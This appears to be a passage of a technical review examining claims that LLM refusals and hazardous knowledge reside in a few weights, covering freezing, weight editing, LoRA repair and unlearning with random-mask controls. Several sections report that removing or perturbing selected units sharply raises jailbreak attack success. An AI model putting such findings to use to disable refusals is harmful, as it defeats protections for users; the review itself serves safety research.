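| Freezing selected weights protects safety | The frozen set may leave some modules almost untrainable | Freeze the same number of random weights in each module and train to the same loss |
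| Editing a few weights restores safety | The edit may fall in modules where any edit has a large effect | Make the same kind of edit to random weights, with the same number in each module |

### Whether training changes only a few weights

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Nearly every matrix had a similarly sparse update, so the changes were not concentrated in particular matrices, and enrichment ratios would be close to 1.

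*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu et al., 2025) attributes part of this sparsity to number precision. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values in this format differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, and a change of less than half that gap disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. If each training step moves the weight by a millionth, it takes about 61 steps in the same direction to produce a visible change.

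Many training programs keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. The saved 16-bit model still has exactly the old values in those positions, so the sparsity describes that model correctly, but it is poor evidence that training selectively updated the weights that did change.

Rounding hides changes in large weights first, while a fixed cut-off on the size of the change can hide changes in small weights first. Suppose the weights in two modules follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.04.

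| What training does to every weight | What counts as changed | Module with small weights | Module with large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it by 0.00004 | Any difference in bfloat16 | 88% | 30% |
| Moves it by 1% of its own size | A difference above 0.0001 | 32% | 80% |

Training affects both modules alike in each row, yet either one can look like the main site of change. Layer shape matters because common initialisation schemes give smaller weights to matrices with more inputs. A safety study that locates damage this way should compare the 32-bit copies of the weights, report changes relative to each module's typical weight, and repeat the analysis on training that didn't weaken refusals.

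A related claim concerns the roles of units rather than the values of weights. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, which should need only a few units. Their units are the inner channels of attention and the MLP. They score channel $j$ by

$$I_j = \mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2^2,$$

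where $X_j$ is the channel's activation and $w_j$ is the column of weights that reads it. Because it includes the column's norm, this score avoids the scale problem that affects raw activation differences.

They standardise the scores within each layer and rank channels across the whole model by safety score minus the score on ordinary instructions. The top channels are the "safety-critical units". As with other normalised scores, layers with a few extreme values can still dominate the ranking.

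In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing these units, 1.3% of the total, raised attack success from 18% to 84% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Average accuracy fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised attack success from 29% to 93% and lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%. Neither test included a matched random control.

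Li and Kim scored the channels again after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. More than 65% of the units first classed as safety-critical now belonged to another group, and Li and Kim conclude that training had converted these units to other uses. But membership of such a small group is unstable. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.8, about 61% of the units in the top 1.3% of the first set will be missing from the top 1.3% of the second. Scoring the original model twice, with different prompts, would show how much turnover occurs without training.

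### Freezing the highest-scoring weights

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights behind refusals would preserve the refusals during fine-tuning. They froze the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat that scored highest on refusals and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The table shows attack success in ordinary use.

| Training examples | 0% frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
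|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Each of the unusual percentages of frozen weights is 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% or 70% multiplied by 0.961, and the block matrices hold 96.1% of this model's weights. They therefore seem to have frozen the same share of every row, which would match the row-by-row ranking behind their pruning masks. If so, every module lost the same share of its trainable weights, and layer size cannot explain the result.

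With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered attack success by five percentage points. The test used only 100 requests, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Freezing a random set with the same number of weights in each module would be unlikely to do much worse.

With 10 examples, the fall from 0.53 to 0.23 is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with which weights were frozen. Freezing a random 67% of the weights would also slow learning. If every trainable weight moved by the same amount, a random freeze would remove about 67% of the update's expected first-order effect on refusals. Freezing the highest-scoring weights should remove more if the scores are informative, but measuring the difference requires a random control. The two freezes should be compared at equal training loss, because a model that has learned less from the new examples will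 usually have lost less of its old behaviour.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Their result fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly. It does show that freezing the weights whose removal disables refusals doesn't necessarily preserve refusals during fine-tuning.

### When freezing appears to work

Li and Kim report more success than the earlier method, and they attribute this to freezing whole channels chosen across the model instead of individual weights chosen locally. They also emphasise that their method still works when the model is fine-tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, while the earlier one failed after 50.

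These two results don't show which kind of freezing works better, because fine-tuning did far less damage to Li and Kim's unprotected model than to Wei and colleagues'. Wei and colleagues saw attack success reach 94% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. Li and Kim's fully fine-tuned model answered only 5.3% of requests from the same benchmark family, also judged by refusal phrases.

A second benchmark, HEx-PHI, shows the effect of the choice of units in more detail. The table gives the percentage of its 330 requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully after fine-tuning on Alpaca, according to a safety classifier. The rate before fine-tuning was 2.42%.

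| What was frozen | Reported or implied share | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 18.40% |
| Safety neurons found by the method of Zhao and colleagues | 0.4% | 13.33% |
| A larger set from the same method | 6.3% | 12.42% |
| Safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units | about 7% | 12.12% |
| All of blocks 6 to 14 | 28.1% | 12.12% |
| Safety-critical units and more complex units | 28.1% | 8.18% |
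| Safety-critical units and all complex units | about 72% | 7.88% |

Complex units are channels that matter for both safety and general ability. They make up most of the model, and their share is 100% minus the shares of the other groups.

At a budget of 6% to 7%, the two selection methods differ by one response. This is consistent with the number of frozen units mattering more than which units were frozen, although both methods may also have found useful units. At 28.1%, spreading the frozen units across the model worked better than freezing nine whole blocks, but this comparison changes both the units and their allocation, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Equal shares of channels also don't guarantee equal shares of weights, because an MLP channel in this model has 12,288 weights, while an attention channel's value row and output column together have 8,192.

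Li and Kim guarded against undertraining as an explanation by doubling the training time for their method, so that its training loss was at least as low as in ordinary fine-tuning. They also compared it with methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of added weights. These methods damaged refusals more than full fine-tuning did, so they argue that protection doesn't come just from updating fewer weights. But LoRA can still alter every entry of the matrices it is attached to, and the methods used different learning rates. Freezing the same number of channels in each module, but choosing them at random, would be a much closer test.

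Freezing helped less in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on Dolly raised the harmful-answer rate from 5.75% to 60%, or to 42% with the safety-critical and all complex units frozen. These experiments also froze the first 12 of the model's 32 blocks to save computation, which makes it harder to determine what share of the weights was responsible for the remaining protection.

### A score that changes the allocation

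Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, use one score for both freezing and editing. They call it expected safety impact:

$$\mathrm{ESI}(\theta_i)=\left|\sigma(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

$S$ is the average probability, according to a judge model, that an answer to a harmful request is safe. The method calculates the gradient of $S$ by replacing the answering model's discrete choice of words with a smooth approximation that the judge can take as input. The factor $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, meant to estimate how far a weight is likely to move.

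They compute $\sigma$ from one copy of the model, which has only one value for each weight. A single value has no spread, so $\sigma$ presumably measures the spread of values in the matrix that contains the weight. If so, $\sigma$ cannot change the ranking within a matrix, because it multiplies every gradient there by the same number. It affects only how many weights each matrix contributes to the global top 1%, so any gain from including $\sigma$ would depend on that allocation.

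They tested the masks by adding random noise to the selected weights. The table shows attack success with noise added to 1% of each model's weights. It counts only answers that fully carried out the harmful request, so broken text doesn't inflate the figures.

| Model | Undisturbed | Uniform random | SNIP | Expected safety impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
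| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (experts) | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (experts) | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

The new score clearly finds more sensitive weights than uniform random selection does. It is less clear how much of this difference depends on the particular weights chosen rather than on which modules they are in, because the random mask doesn't match the number of weights the score selects in each module. In Llama-3-8B, a random mask would place about 70% of its weights in the MLP, 13% in the embedding and output matrices, and under 2% in the value matrices. The random mask is an even weaker control for mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, so most of the randomly disturbed weights are not used to process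 a given token.

Qi and colleagues also conclude that safety-critical weights in ordinary models lie mainly in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, and that they shift to the experts of late layers in mixture-of-experts models. A global weight-times-gradient threshold can favour value matrices for a reason unrelated to safety: several query heads share each value head. But their chart sums the scores in each module instead of counting selected weights, and a sum tends to favour large modules. Value matrices hold only 1.9% of the block weights in Llama-3-8B, so their prominence is hard to attribute to size, though it could still reflect their importance for text in general.

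Going by the dimensions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts hold about 97% of the weights in each block, so they would dominate the sum even if every weight had the same score. But size can't explain why late blocks score higher than early ones, since all 48 blocks have the same shape. Late blocks may simply have larger gradients, and repeating the calculation with a score for some harmless property of the answers would test this.

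The best evidence that restricting training can protect refusals also relies on the same score. Qi and colleagues compared training only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores with training a random 10%. On a news classification task, training the low-scoring weights raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 78.0% to 90.5% and attack success from 15.0% to 15.8%. Training the random weights raised accuracy to 89.8% and attack success to 25.4%. The pattern was similar on medical questions and school mathematics, and in two Qwen models.

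Slower learning is not a plausible explanation, because both versions learned the task equally well. The result might instead depend on how the trained weights are distributed across the model. The lowest-scoring tenth could lie mostly in a few modules or blocks that have little influence on refusals, whichever of their weights are trained. Training a random set with the same number of weights in each matrix would distinguish this effect of location from a real difference between neighbouring weights.

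### Training a few weights to add refusals

For models that had no safety training, Qi and colleagues did the reverse and trained only the highest-scoring 1%. After 100 steps on examples of refusals, attack success in the base version of Llama-3-8B fell from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it to 32.7%, and training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. (Elsewhere they give 9.1% and 35.0% for what appears to be the same comparison of selected and random weights.)

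Training for a fixed number of steps favours weights with large gradients, which by design have the greatest immediate effect on the safety score. The experiment therefore shows that training the chosen weights is an efficient way to add refusals. It doesn't show that training other weights for longer would fail, or that an aligned model's refusals depend on the chosen weights.

Li and Kim got good results from almost the opposite choice. They taught Llama-7B to follow instructions by training only the 20% of channels that seemed least important. The model scored 3.5 for helpfulness in the first turn of a conversation, compared with 2.83 after full training, but it did worse on a broad knowledge test (33.7% against 37.8%). Although the experiment tested instruction-following rather than refusals, it is a reason not to infer where a behaviour is stored from where training can add it.

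### Why adapters have their own size asymmetry

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, or factors, to a matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA,\qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times n_{\text{in}}},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}}\times r}.$$

The size of $A$ depends on the module's input width, $n_{\text{in}}$, and the size of $B$ on its output width, $n_{\text{out}}$. The adapter has $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ weights, while the matrix it modifies has $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. With a rank $r$ of 128, adapters on every module of a Llama-3-8B block would have the following sizes.

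| Module | Weights in $A$ (thousands) | Weights in $B$ (thousands) | Share of adapter weights | Share of block weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, output (each) | 524 | 524 | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Key, value (each) | 524 | 131 | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Gate, up (each) | 524 | 1,835 | 22.5% | 26.9% |
| Down | 1,835 | 524 | 22.5% | 26.9% |

A random mask over the adapters would have 32.5% of its weights in attention, compared with 19.2% for a random mask over the original matrices. Analysts who compared the adapter mask with the original matrices' size shares would therefore find attention enriched by a factor of 1.7. The random mask would also have most of the gate adapter's selected weights in $B$ and most of the down adapter's in $A$, because of the widths alone.

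In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues used rank-128 adapters on Llama-3-8B to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. They built a reference adapter by exaggerating the difference between a safer adapter and a less safe one. They then selected about 20% of the entries in each factor and copied them from the reference into the fine-tuned model, concentrating on layers where these entries had drifted furthest.

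The mask selects the same share of every factor, so it can't show which modules matter most. That share also understates the reach of the edit, because copying a fifth of the adapter can alter every weight in the matrix it modifies. Each entry of $BA$ is a sum of 128 products, and about 36% of those products would involve at least one selected entry if the selected positions were random.

Magnitude is a questionable guide to which entries of $A$ matter for safety. Standard LoRA software starts $B$ at zero and fills $A$ with random numbers, commonly up to $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 inputs. For most alignment methods, Yi and colleagues trained for about 750 steps at a learning rate of 0.000002, enough to move an entry by roughly 0.0015. If they used the standard starting values, the largest entries of $A$ after training would mostly be those that started large. Their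 method ranks entries after a low-rank projection, which mixes the rows of $A$ but keeps this randomness. Different random starts could then also contribute to the low overlap that Li and colleagues found between some NLSR masks.

The selection still helped compared with a random control. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 56.6% of test requests. Copying randomly chosen entries from the reference lowered this to 46.1%, and copying the entries chosen by NLSR lowered it to 20.4%. Selections by SNIP and Wanda lowered it to 30.1% and 31.4%. Random copying achieved 29% of NLSR's improvement, presumably because almost any part of a safer adapter carries some of its effect. The rest could come from choosing better entries or from allocating them differently across layers, since it isn't stated whether the random control copied the same number of entries in each layer.

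Weight size can also distort the choice of damaged layers. At the same similarity cut-off, models aligned with ORPO had less than a fifth as many "broken" layers as models aligned with KTO. But Yi and colleagues trained the ORPO models with a learning rate 100 times as high, which probably produced larger adapter weights. The same later change would alter larger weights proportionally less, so the ORPO adapters could look better preserved without being any safer. After fine-tuning, the ORPO model was more harmful than the KTO model (61.5% against 55.1%).

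### Editing neurons without training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) addresses models that refuse harmful requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data. The method selects rows of the gate and up matrices and calculates one low-rank change to the weights in those rows. The change moves the rows' responses to harmful requests in other languages towards the English pattern, and the calculation penalises changes in their responses to harmless text.

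A row qualifies if its average activation rises on harmful requests by at least two standard deviations more than is typical for its layer, or if the gap in its activation between harmful and harmless requests exceeds one standard deviation of the row's own activations. Neither rule depends on a layer's overall activation scale. The number of rows selected can vary between layers, but all the candidates are in the MLP, so the method provides no evidence that safety is located there rather than in attention.

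Across eight languages, the edit lowered the share of unsafe answers from 28.3% to 17.5% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 11.3% to 5.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect varied by language. In the Llama model, unsafe answers to the 313 Japanese requests fell from 149 to 81, while unsafe answers to the Hebrew requests rose from 109 to 115.

Liang and colleagues assume that a sparse set of neurons can control safety, and they didn't apply the edit to random neurons. When they chose neurons with a simple classifier trained to recognise harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers was even lower, at 14.9%. But changing only the rank of the edit moved the result between 14.9% and 17.5% with the original neurons, so the lower rate doesn't show that the classifier's neurons are better. Most of the benefit may come from fitting the model's responses to the English pattern, which might work with many sets of neurons.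 Repeating the calculation with random gate and up rows, matched in number within each matrix, would show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

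## Checking claims about targeted unlearning

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data, or a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In AI safety it complements refusals, because a model that has lost its knowledge of weapons research cannot reveal it when a refusal fails. Researchers use a forget set to specify what the model should lose and a retain set to specify what it should keep. Targeted methods change only selected weights, usually on the argument that those weights contain the unwanted knowledge and that leaving the others unchanged protects the model's remaining abilities.

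### How the methods choose weights

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computes the gradient of the model's error on the forget set and takes its absolute value for each weight. It uses the median of these values across the whole model as the threshold, freezes the half of the weights below it, and fine-tunes the rest with random wrong labels for the forget images and correct labels for the retained ones.

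Because SalUn uses the gradient alone, rescaling the weights can change its selection even if the network still classifies every image identically.

Selective Synaptic Dampening compares two scores for each weight and needs no fine-tuning. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, average the squared gradient over the forget set, $F_i^{\text{forget}}$, and over all the training data, $F_i^{\text{all}}$. They select a weight if

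$$\frac{F_i^{\text{forget}}}{F_i^{\text{all}}} > \alpha,$$

and multiply it by $\lambda F_i^{\text{all}}/F_i^{\text{forget}}$, or by 1 if that is smaller. The cut-off $\alpha$ is the same for every layer, but it applies to a ratio, and the number of selected weights is not fixed in advance. For one class of CIFAR-20 (images in 20 broad classes), the method lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 1.8%, while accuracy on the other classes went from 82.6% to 83.2%.

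WAGLE is a method for language models. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight by

$$S_i = \theta_i g_i^{\text{forget}} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_i^{\text{retain}} g_i^{\text{forget}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the weight and the two $g_i$ are its gradients on the forget and retain sets. The first term is the signed SNIP score, and the second accounts for the effect on retained abilities. They rank the absolute values of $S_i$, select an overall share of the weights and fine-tune only those. The share that comes from each module can vary, so this is a global threshold.

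The constant $\gamma$ largely determines which term dominates the score. Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$ for two of their four tasks. For a weight of 0.02, the second term then outweighs the first whenever the retain gradient exceeds $2 \times 10^{-8}$ in size, so the score is probably close to a product of two gradients. For the other two tasks they set $\gamma$ to 10,000 or more, so the score is little more than the SNIP term.

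Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove whole neurons, either in the MLP or in attention. They usually measure a neuron's importance by its average absolute activation and rank neurons by the ratio

$$\text{score} = \frac{I^{\text{forget}}}{I^{\text{retain}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They zero the top 2%, recompute the activations and repeat.

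They found that MLP neurons were more specialised than attention neurons in three of four models. They measured specialisation as the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code, the ability they wanted to remove, and the drop on general text. In OPT-1.3B the gap was 59.6 percentage points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons, but in Pythia-1.4B it was 46.2 and 46.6. Both models have four times as many MLP neurons as attention neurons in each block, so this size difference alone cannot explain the OPT result.

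### When a ratio cancels a layer's scale

Suppose the importance of item $i$ in layer $l$ is $a_l u_i$ on the forget set and $b_l v_i$ on the retain set. The factors $a_l$ and $b_l$ apply to the whole layer and may reflect its size or scale, while $u_i$ and $v_i$ vary between items. Then

$$\frac{a_l u_i}{b_l v_i} = \frac{a_l}{b_l}\cdot\frac{u_i}{v_i}.$$

The layer factor disappears from the ranking if $a_l/b_l$ is the same in every layer. For example, under the conservation law for simple networks, a layer's average signed score is inversely proportional to its size whatever the data, so the ratio of the layer's forget and retain averages cancels the effect of size exactly. A ratio also cancels arbitrary rescaling, such as doubling one matrix and halving the next, because rescaling changes a weight's forget and retain scores by the same factor.

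Cancellation fails if squared gradients are distributed differently across layers for the forget and retain sets. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reports these distributions for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the last two of the network's four stages and the classifier head accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set and 95% on the retain set. The forget-to-retain ratio of average squared gradients would therefore be about 1.7 times as high in the earlier layers as in the later ones. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 81% and 79%, so the ratio would be slightly higher in the later layers.

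The constant $\epsilon$ also prevents activation scale from cancelling fully. Three neurons could each be twice as active on the forget set as on the retain set, with retain activations of 1, 0.01 and 0.001. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, their scores are 1.98, 1.00 and 0.18. A layer with small activations would then supply few of the selected neurons, even if its neurons were just as specialised.

Other ways of combining the scores do not cancel the layer factor. If $a_l = b_l$, subtracting the retain score gives $a_l(u_i - v_i)$, which is still proportional to the factor. Multiplying the scores gives $a_l^2 u_i v_i$, so a layer whose gradients are three times as large has scores nine times as large. WAGLE's second term is such a product, so WAGLE's allocation could be more sensitive to gradient scale than SalUn's.

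Jia and colleagues selected 80% of the weights in a Llama-2-7B chat model and found higher densities of selected weights in the value, output and MLP matrices than in the query and key matrices. All four attention matrices in this model are the same size, so size can't explain why the value and output matrices differ from the query and key matrices, but gradient scale could. With 80% of the weights selected, no module can have an enrichment ratio above 1.25, even if all its weights were selected.

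Even with perfect cancellation, larger layers tend to supply more of the mask, so raw counts still need comparing with size shares.

### Global and per-layer thresholds in ResNet-18

In ResNet-18 for small images, whose layers range from 1,728 to 2.36 million weights, the threshold rule strongly affects which layers the selected weights come from. Taking the same share of every layer always puts 75% of the mask's weights in the last stage. With a global gradient threshold, the distribution depends on the gradient scale and the cut-off. The table shows where the selected weights would be.

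| Part of the network | Per-layer threshold | Global, top 50%, measured | Global, top 1%, extrapolated | Global, top 1%, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Stage 1 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 51.8% |
| Stage 2 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| Stage 3 | 18.8% | 20.5% | 26.1% | 12.9% |
| Stage 4 | 75.1% | 71.5% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| Classifier head | 0.05% | 0.09% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

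Habbati and colleagues measured the values in the 50% column from SalUn's masks for CIFAR-10. The two 1% columns are calculated by assuming that gradients are exponentially distributed. The extrapolated column uses the differences in average gradient implied by the share of each part that SalUn selected. For instance, the average in stage 1 is about 1.9 times the average in stage 4. The last column instead assumes that the absolute gradients in every layer add up to the same total.

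SalUn's high cut-off keeps the effect of gradient scale small. At its 50% cut-off, the enrichment ratio is 0.95 for stage 4 and 1.35 for stage 1. With the same gradient scales, a 1% cut-off would give ratios of about 0.5 for stage 4 and 6 for stage 1, and a researcher could easily report that the forgotten class was stored in the early layers.

Some methods rank filters but limit the total number of weights they select. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes ranking neurons across the whole model and selecting channels until they hold 30% of its weights. In ResNet-18, a filter in the last layers has 4,608 weights and one in the first layer has 27, so a single late filter would count toward the limit as much as about 171 first-layer filters.

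Habbati and colleagues' main result is that the choice of mask hardly matters, and layer size also changes the explanation for it. The late layers hold 94% of the weights, so a uniform random mask would place about 94% of its weights there. SalUn's masks place slightly less there, 92.1%. Habbati and colleagues argue that all masks act on these layers because 92% of the squared forget gradient is already there, but that figure is also slightly below the layers' share of the weights.

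The gradient of the random-label objective, which SalUn uses to update the weights, is a partial exception. On CIFAR-10, the late layers hold about 99% of the total squared gradient, and their average per weight is roughly six times that of the earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, they hold 89%, which is again less than those layers' share of the weights.

### Random masks in image models

Habbati and colleagues made a ResNet-18 forget one class at a time, for ten classes and three random seeds. They kept the objective, learning rate and training time fixed and varied only the mask. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero whether they used SalUn's mask, a random half of the weights or no mask. They then tried to recognise the class from the network's internal features, using five example images.

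| CIFAR-10 model | Forgotten class recovered from features |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask of the same size | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |

The three unlearned models were statistically equivalent within a margin of five percentage points, and all had kept most of what retraining removes. On CIFAR-100, this recovery test was too noisy to show whether the models were equivalent, but linear classifiers trained on the three models' features gave results within 0.6 points of one another.

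The random masks only approximately matched SalUn's number of weights in each layer. Moving less than 4% of SalUn's selected weights between parts of the network would reproduce the random masks' uniform allocation. A random half of the network also contains about half of SalUn's weights, so any difference in results between the two kinds of mask is harder to detect. Habbati and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test on three classes with masks covering as little as 10% of the weights. On CIFAR-10 the differences stayed small and had no consistent direction.

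They also report that SalUn's masks overlap with random masks exactly as much as chance predicts, and they treat this as evidence that SalUn chooses weights no better than random. But an independently drawn random mask would overlap that much with any mask, including a perfect one.

Masks for different classes had a Jaccard index of 0.397, almost the same as the 0.395 between a class's mask and one computed from the retain set. Two random masks that each select half the weights would have an index of 0.333, or about 0.338 if they matched SalUn's allocation across the six parts of the network. Most of the overlap above chance therefore comes from weights that have large gradients whichever class is being removed.

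SalUn's selection may matter more for generating images. When Fan and colleagues used a random mask to make an image generator forget aeroplanes, the generator produced noisy pictures for aeroplane prompts and worse pictures for some other classes, which did not happen with SalUn's mask. They support this comparison with sample images rather than scores, and Habbati and colleagues tested only classifiers.

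### Random masks in language models

Research on editing facts raised the same question earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the location that existing methods identified for it. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) then created a partial ground truth by choosing a percentage of the neurons in each layer and training only those to memorise certain texts. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Chang and colleagues also found that attribution methods identified mostly the same neurons for different memorised texts.

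WAGLE's own evaluation includes a random mask on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Jia and colleagues tested three training objectives. Gradient difference raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget answers as rejected responses, and preference optimisation trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know". The table gives average scores for forgetting and utility; higher is better for both.

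| Objective | Forgetting: all weights | Random mask | WAGLE | Utility: all weights | Random mask | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.535 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| NPO | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.562 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.894 |

WAGLE beat the random mask in every comparison, but usually by a small margin. The method works best when it selects between 80% and 95% of the weights. At 90%, a random mask would contain 90% of the weights WAGLE selects, so the comparison is mainly about which tenth of the weights to freeze.

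The only large gap is in utility under NPO, where the random mask also did much worse than training every weight. Freezing a random tenth of the model seems unlikely to cause that much damage, so the result may partly reflect how far each run had gone in trading utility for forgetting.

The test most relevant to safety has no random-mask control. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, WAGLE with NPO had an error rate of 70.3% on hazardous questions, compared with 68.7% when all the weights were trained. Its accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 50.3%, compared with 37.5%. WAGLE was also compared with masks based on magnitude and Wanda, but without a random mask, the gain might come from freezing part of the model, regardless of which weights are frozen.

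Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared methods across the whole trade-off between retention and forgetting instead of at one stopping point. They mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and measured the area under the resulting curve. They also measured forget quality at the point where utility had fallen to 95% of its original level. They applied NPO to the top 10% of value vectors, each of which holds the outgoing weights of one MLP activation unit.

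| Selection of value vectors | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Forget quality | OLMo-2-7B: area | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex (gradients) | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Higher values are better, and random selection did best in all four columns. WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with WAGLE's original procedure. The areas were nearly equal, at 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for random weights, but WAGLE's forget quality was still worse.

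Layer size can't explain the main results, because every block has the same number of value vectors, all of the same length. Depth could explain them if the vectors selected by score are concentrated in blocks where editing does more harm. The test can't rule this out because it had no layer-matched random control.

### Unlearning from the wrong place

The results above could mean that selection is unnecessary, or that current methods fail to find the right weights. To tell which, Lee, Hwang and colleagues decided in advance where the model would store the knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, chose a random 10% of its value vectors, and trained only those on the forget set. They then tried to unlearn the forget set by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

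This comparison already controls for allocation because both sets are uniform random draws with the same expected number of vectors in each block. The researchers tested four unlearning objectives on two models with five seeds. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.619 for the vectors that had learned the material and 0.625 for the others. There was no sign of a large advantage, though five seeds could be too few to detect a small one.

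If a random mask works as well as a selected one, unlearning by that measure does not need the selected weights. The knowledge could still be unevenly spread through the model. In this experiment, the researchers had confined what the model learned from the forget set to a tenth of the value vectors, and changing other vectors still suppressed that knowledge. An answer depends on many calculations, and disrupting any of several can prevent it.

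A selected mask doing better than a random one doesn't show that the knowledge is stored in the selected weights either, since they might just be an efficient place to block the answer. Location is also not the only possible reason that unlearning is difficult. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes location from entanglement, the amount of structure that the unwanted knowledge shares with knowledge the model should keep.

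### Resistance to relearning

Two models can score equally well on forgetting and still differ in how easily the unlearned knowledge returns. If one edit blocks access to the knowledge and another removes it, a little further training may undo only the first. The location of the edited weights could affect how easily the knowledge returns even when it doesn't affect the forgetting score.

Habbati and colleagues found a related effect when they froze the last stage and the classifier head of ResNet-18, leaving only 24.8% of the weights trainable. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, however, five examples recovered the class 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. The choice of layers clearly affected what remained in the features, although the two methods' masks also differed in size. A linear classifier still identified the class about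 equally well in both models (92.2% and 92.5%), so neither method had erased it.

*Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that unlearning in language models resists relearning better when it targets components with particular roles in recalling facts. The related *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) contrasts MLP layers that look facts up with components that later extract the answer. The hypothesis is that editing only the extraction step leaves the fact available by another route. The 2024 paper also breaks down each selection by parameter count, which helps separate the effect of a component's role from that of its size. A further control would edit the same number of randomly chosen MLP layers.

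To test relearning when the location of the knowledge is known, Boglioni and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on invented personal details of people divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes identified the weights assigned to the three groups to be forgotten, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

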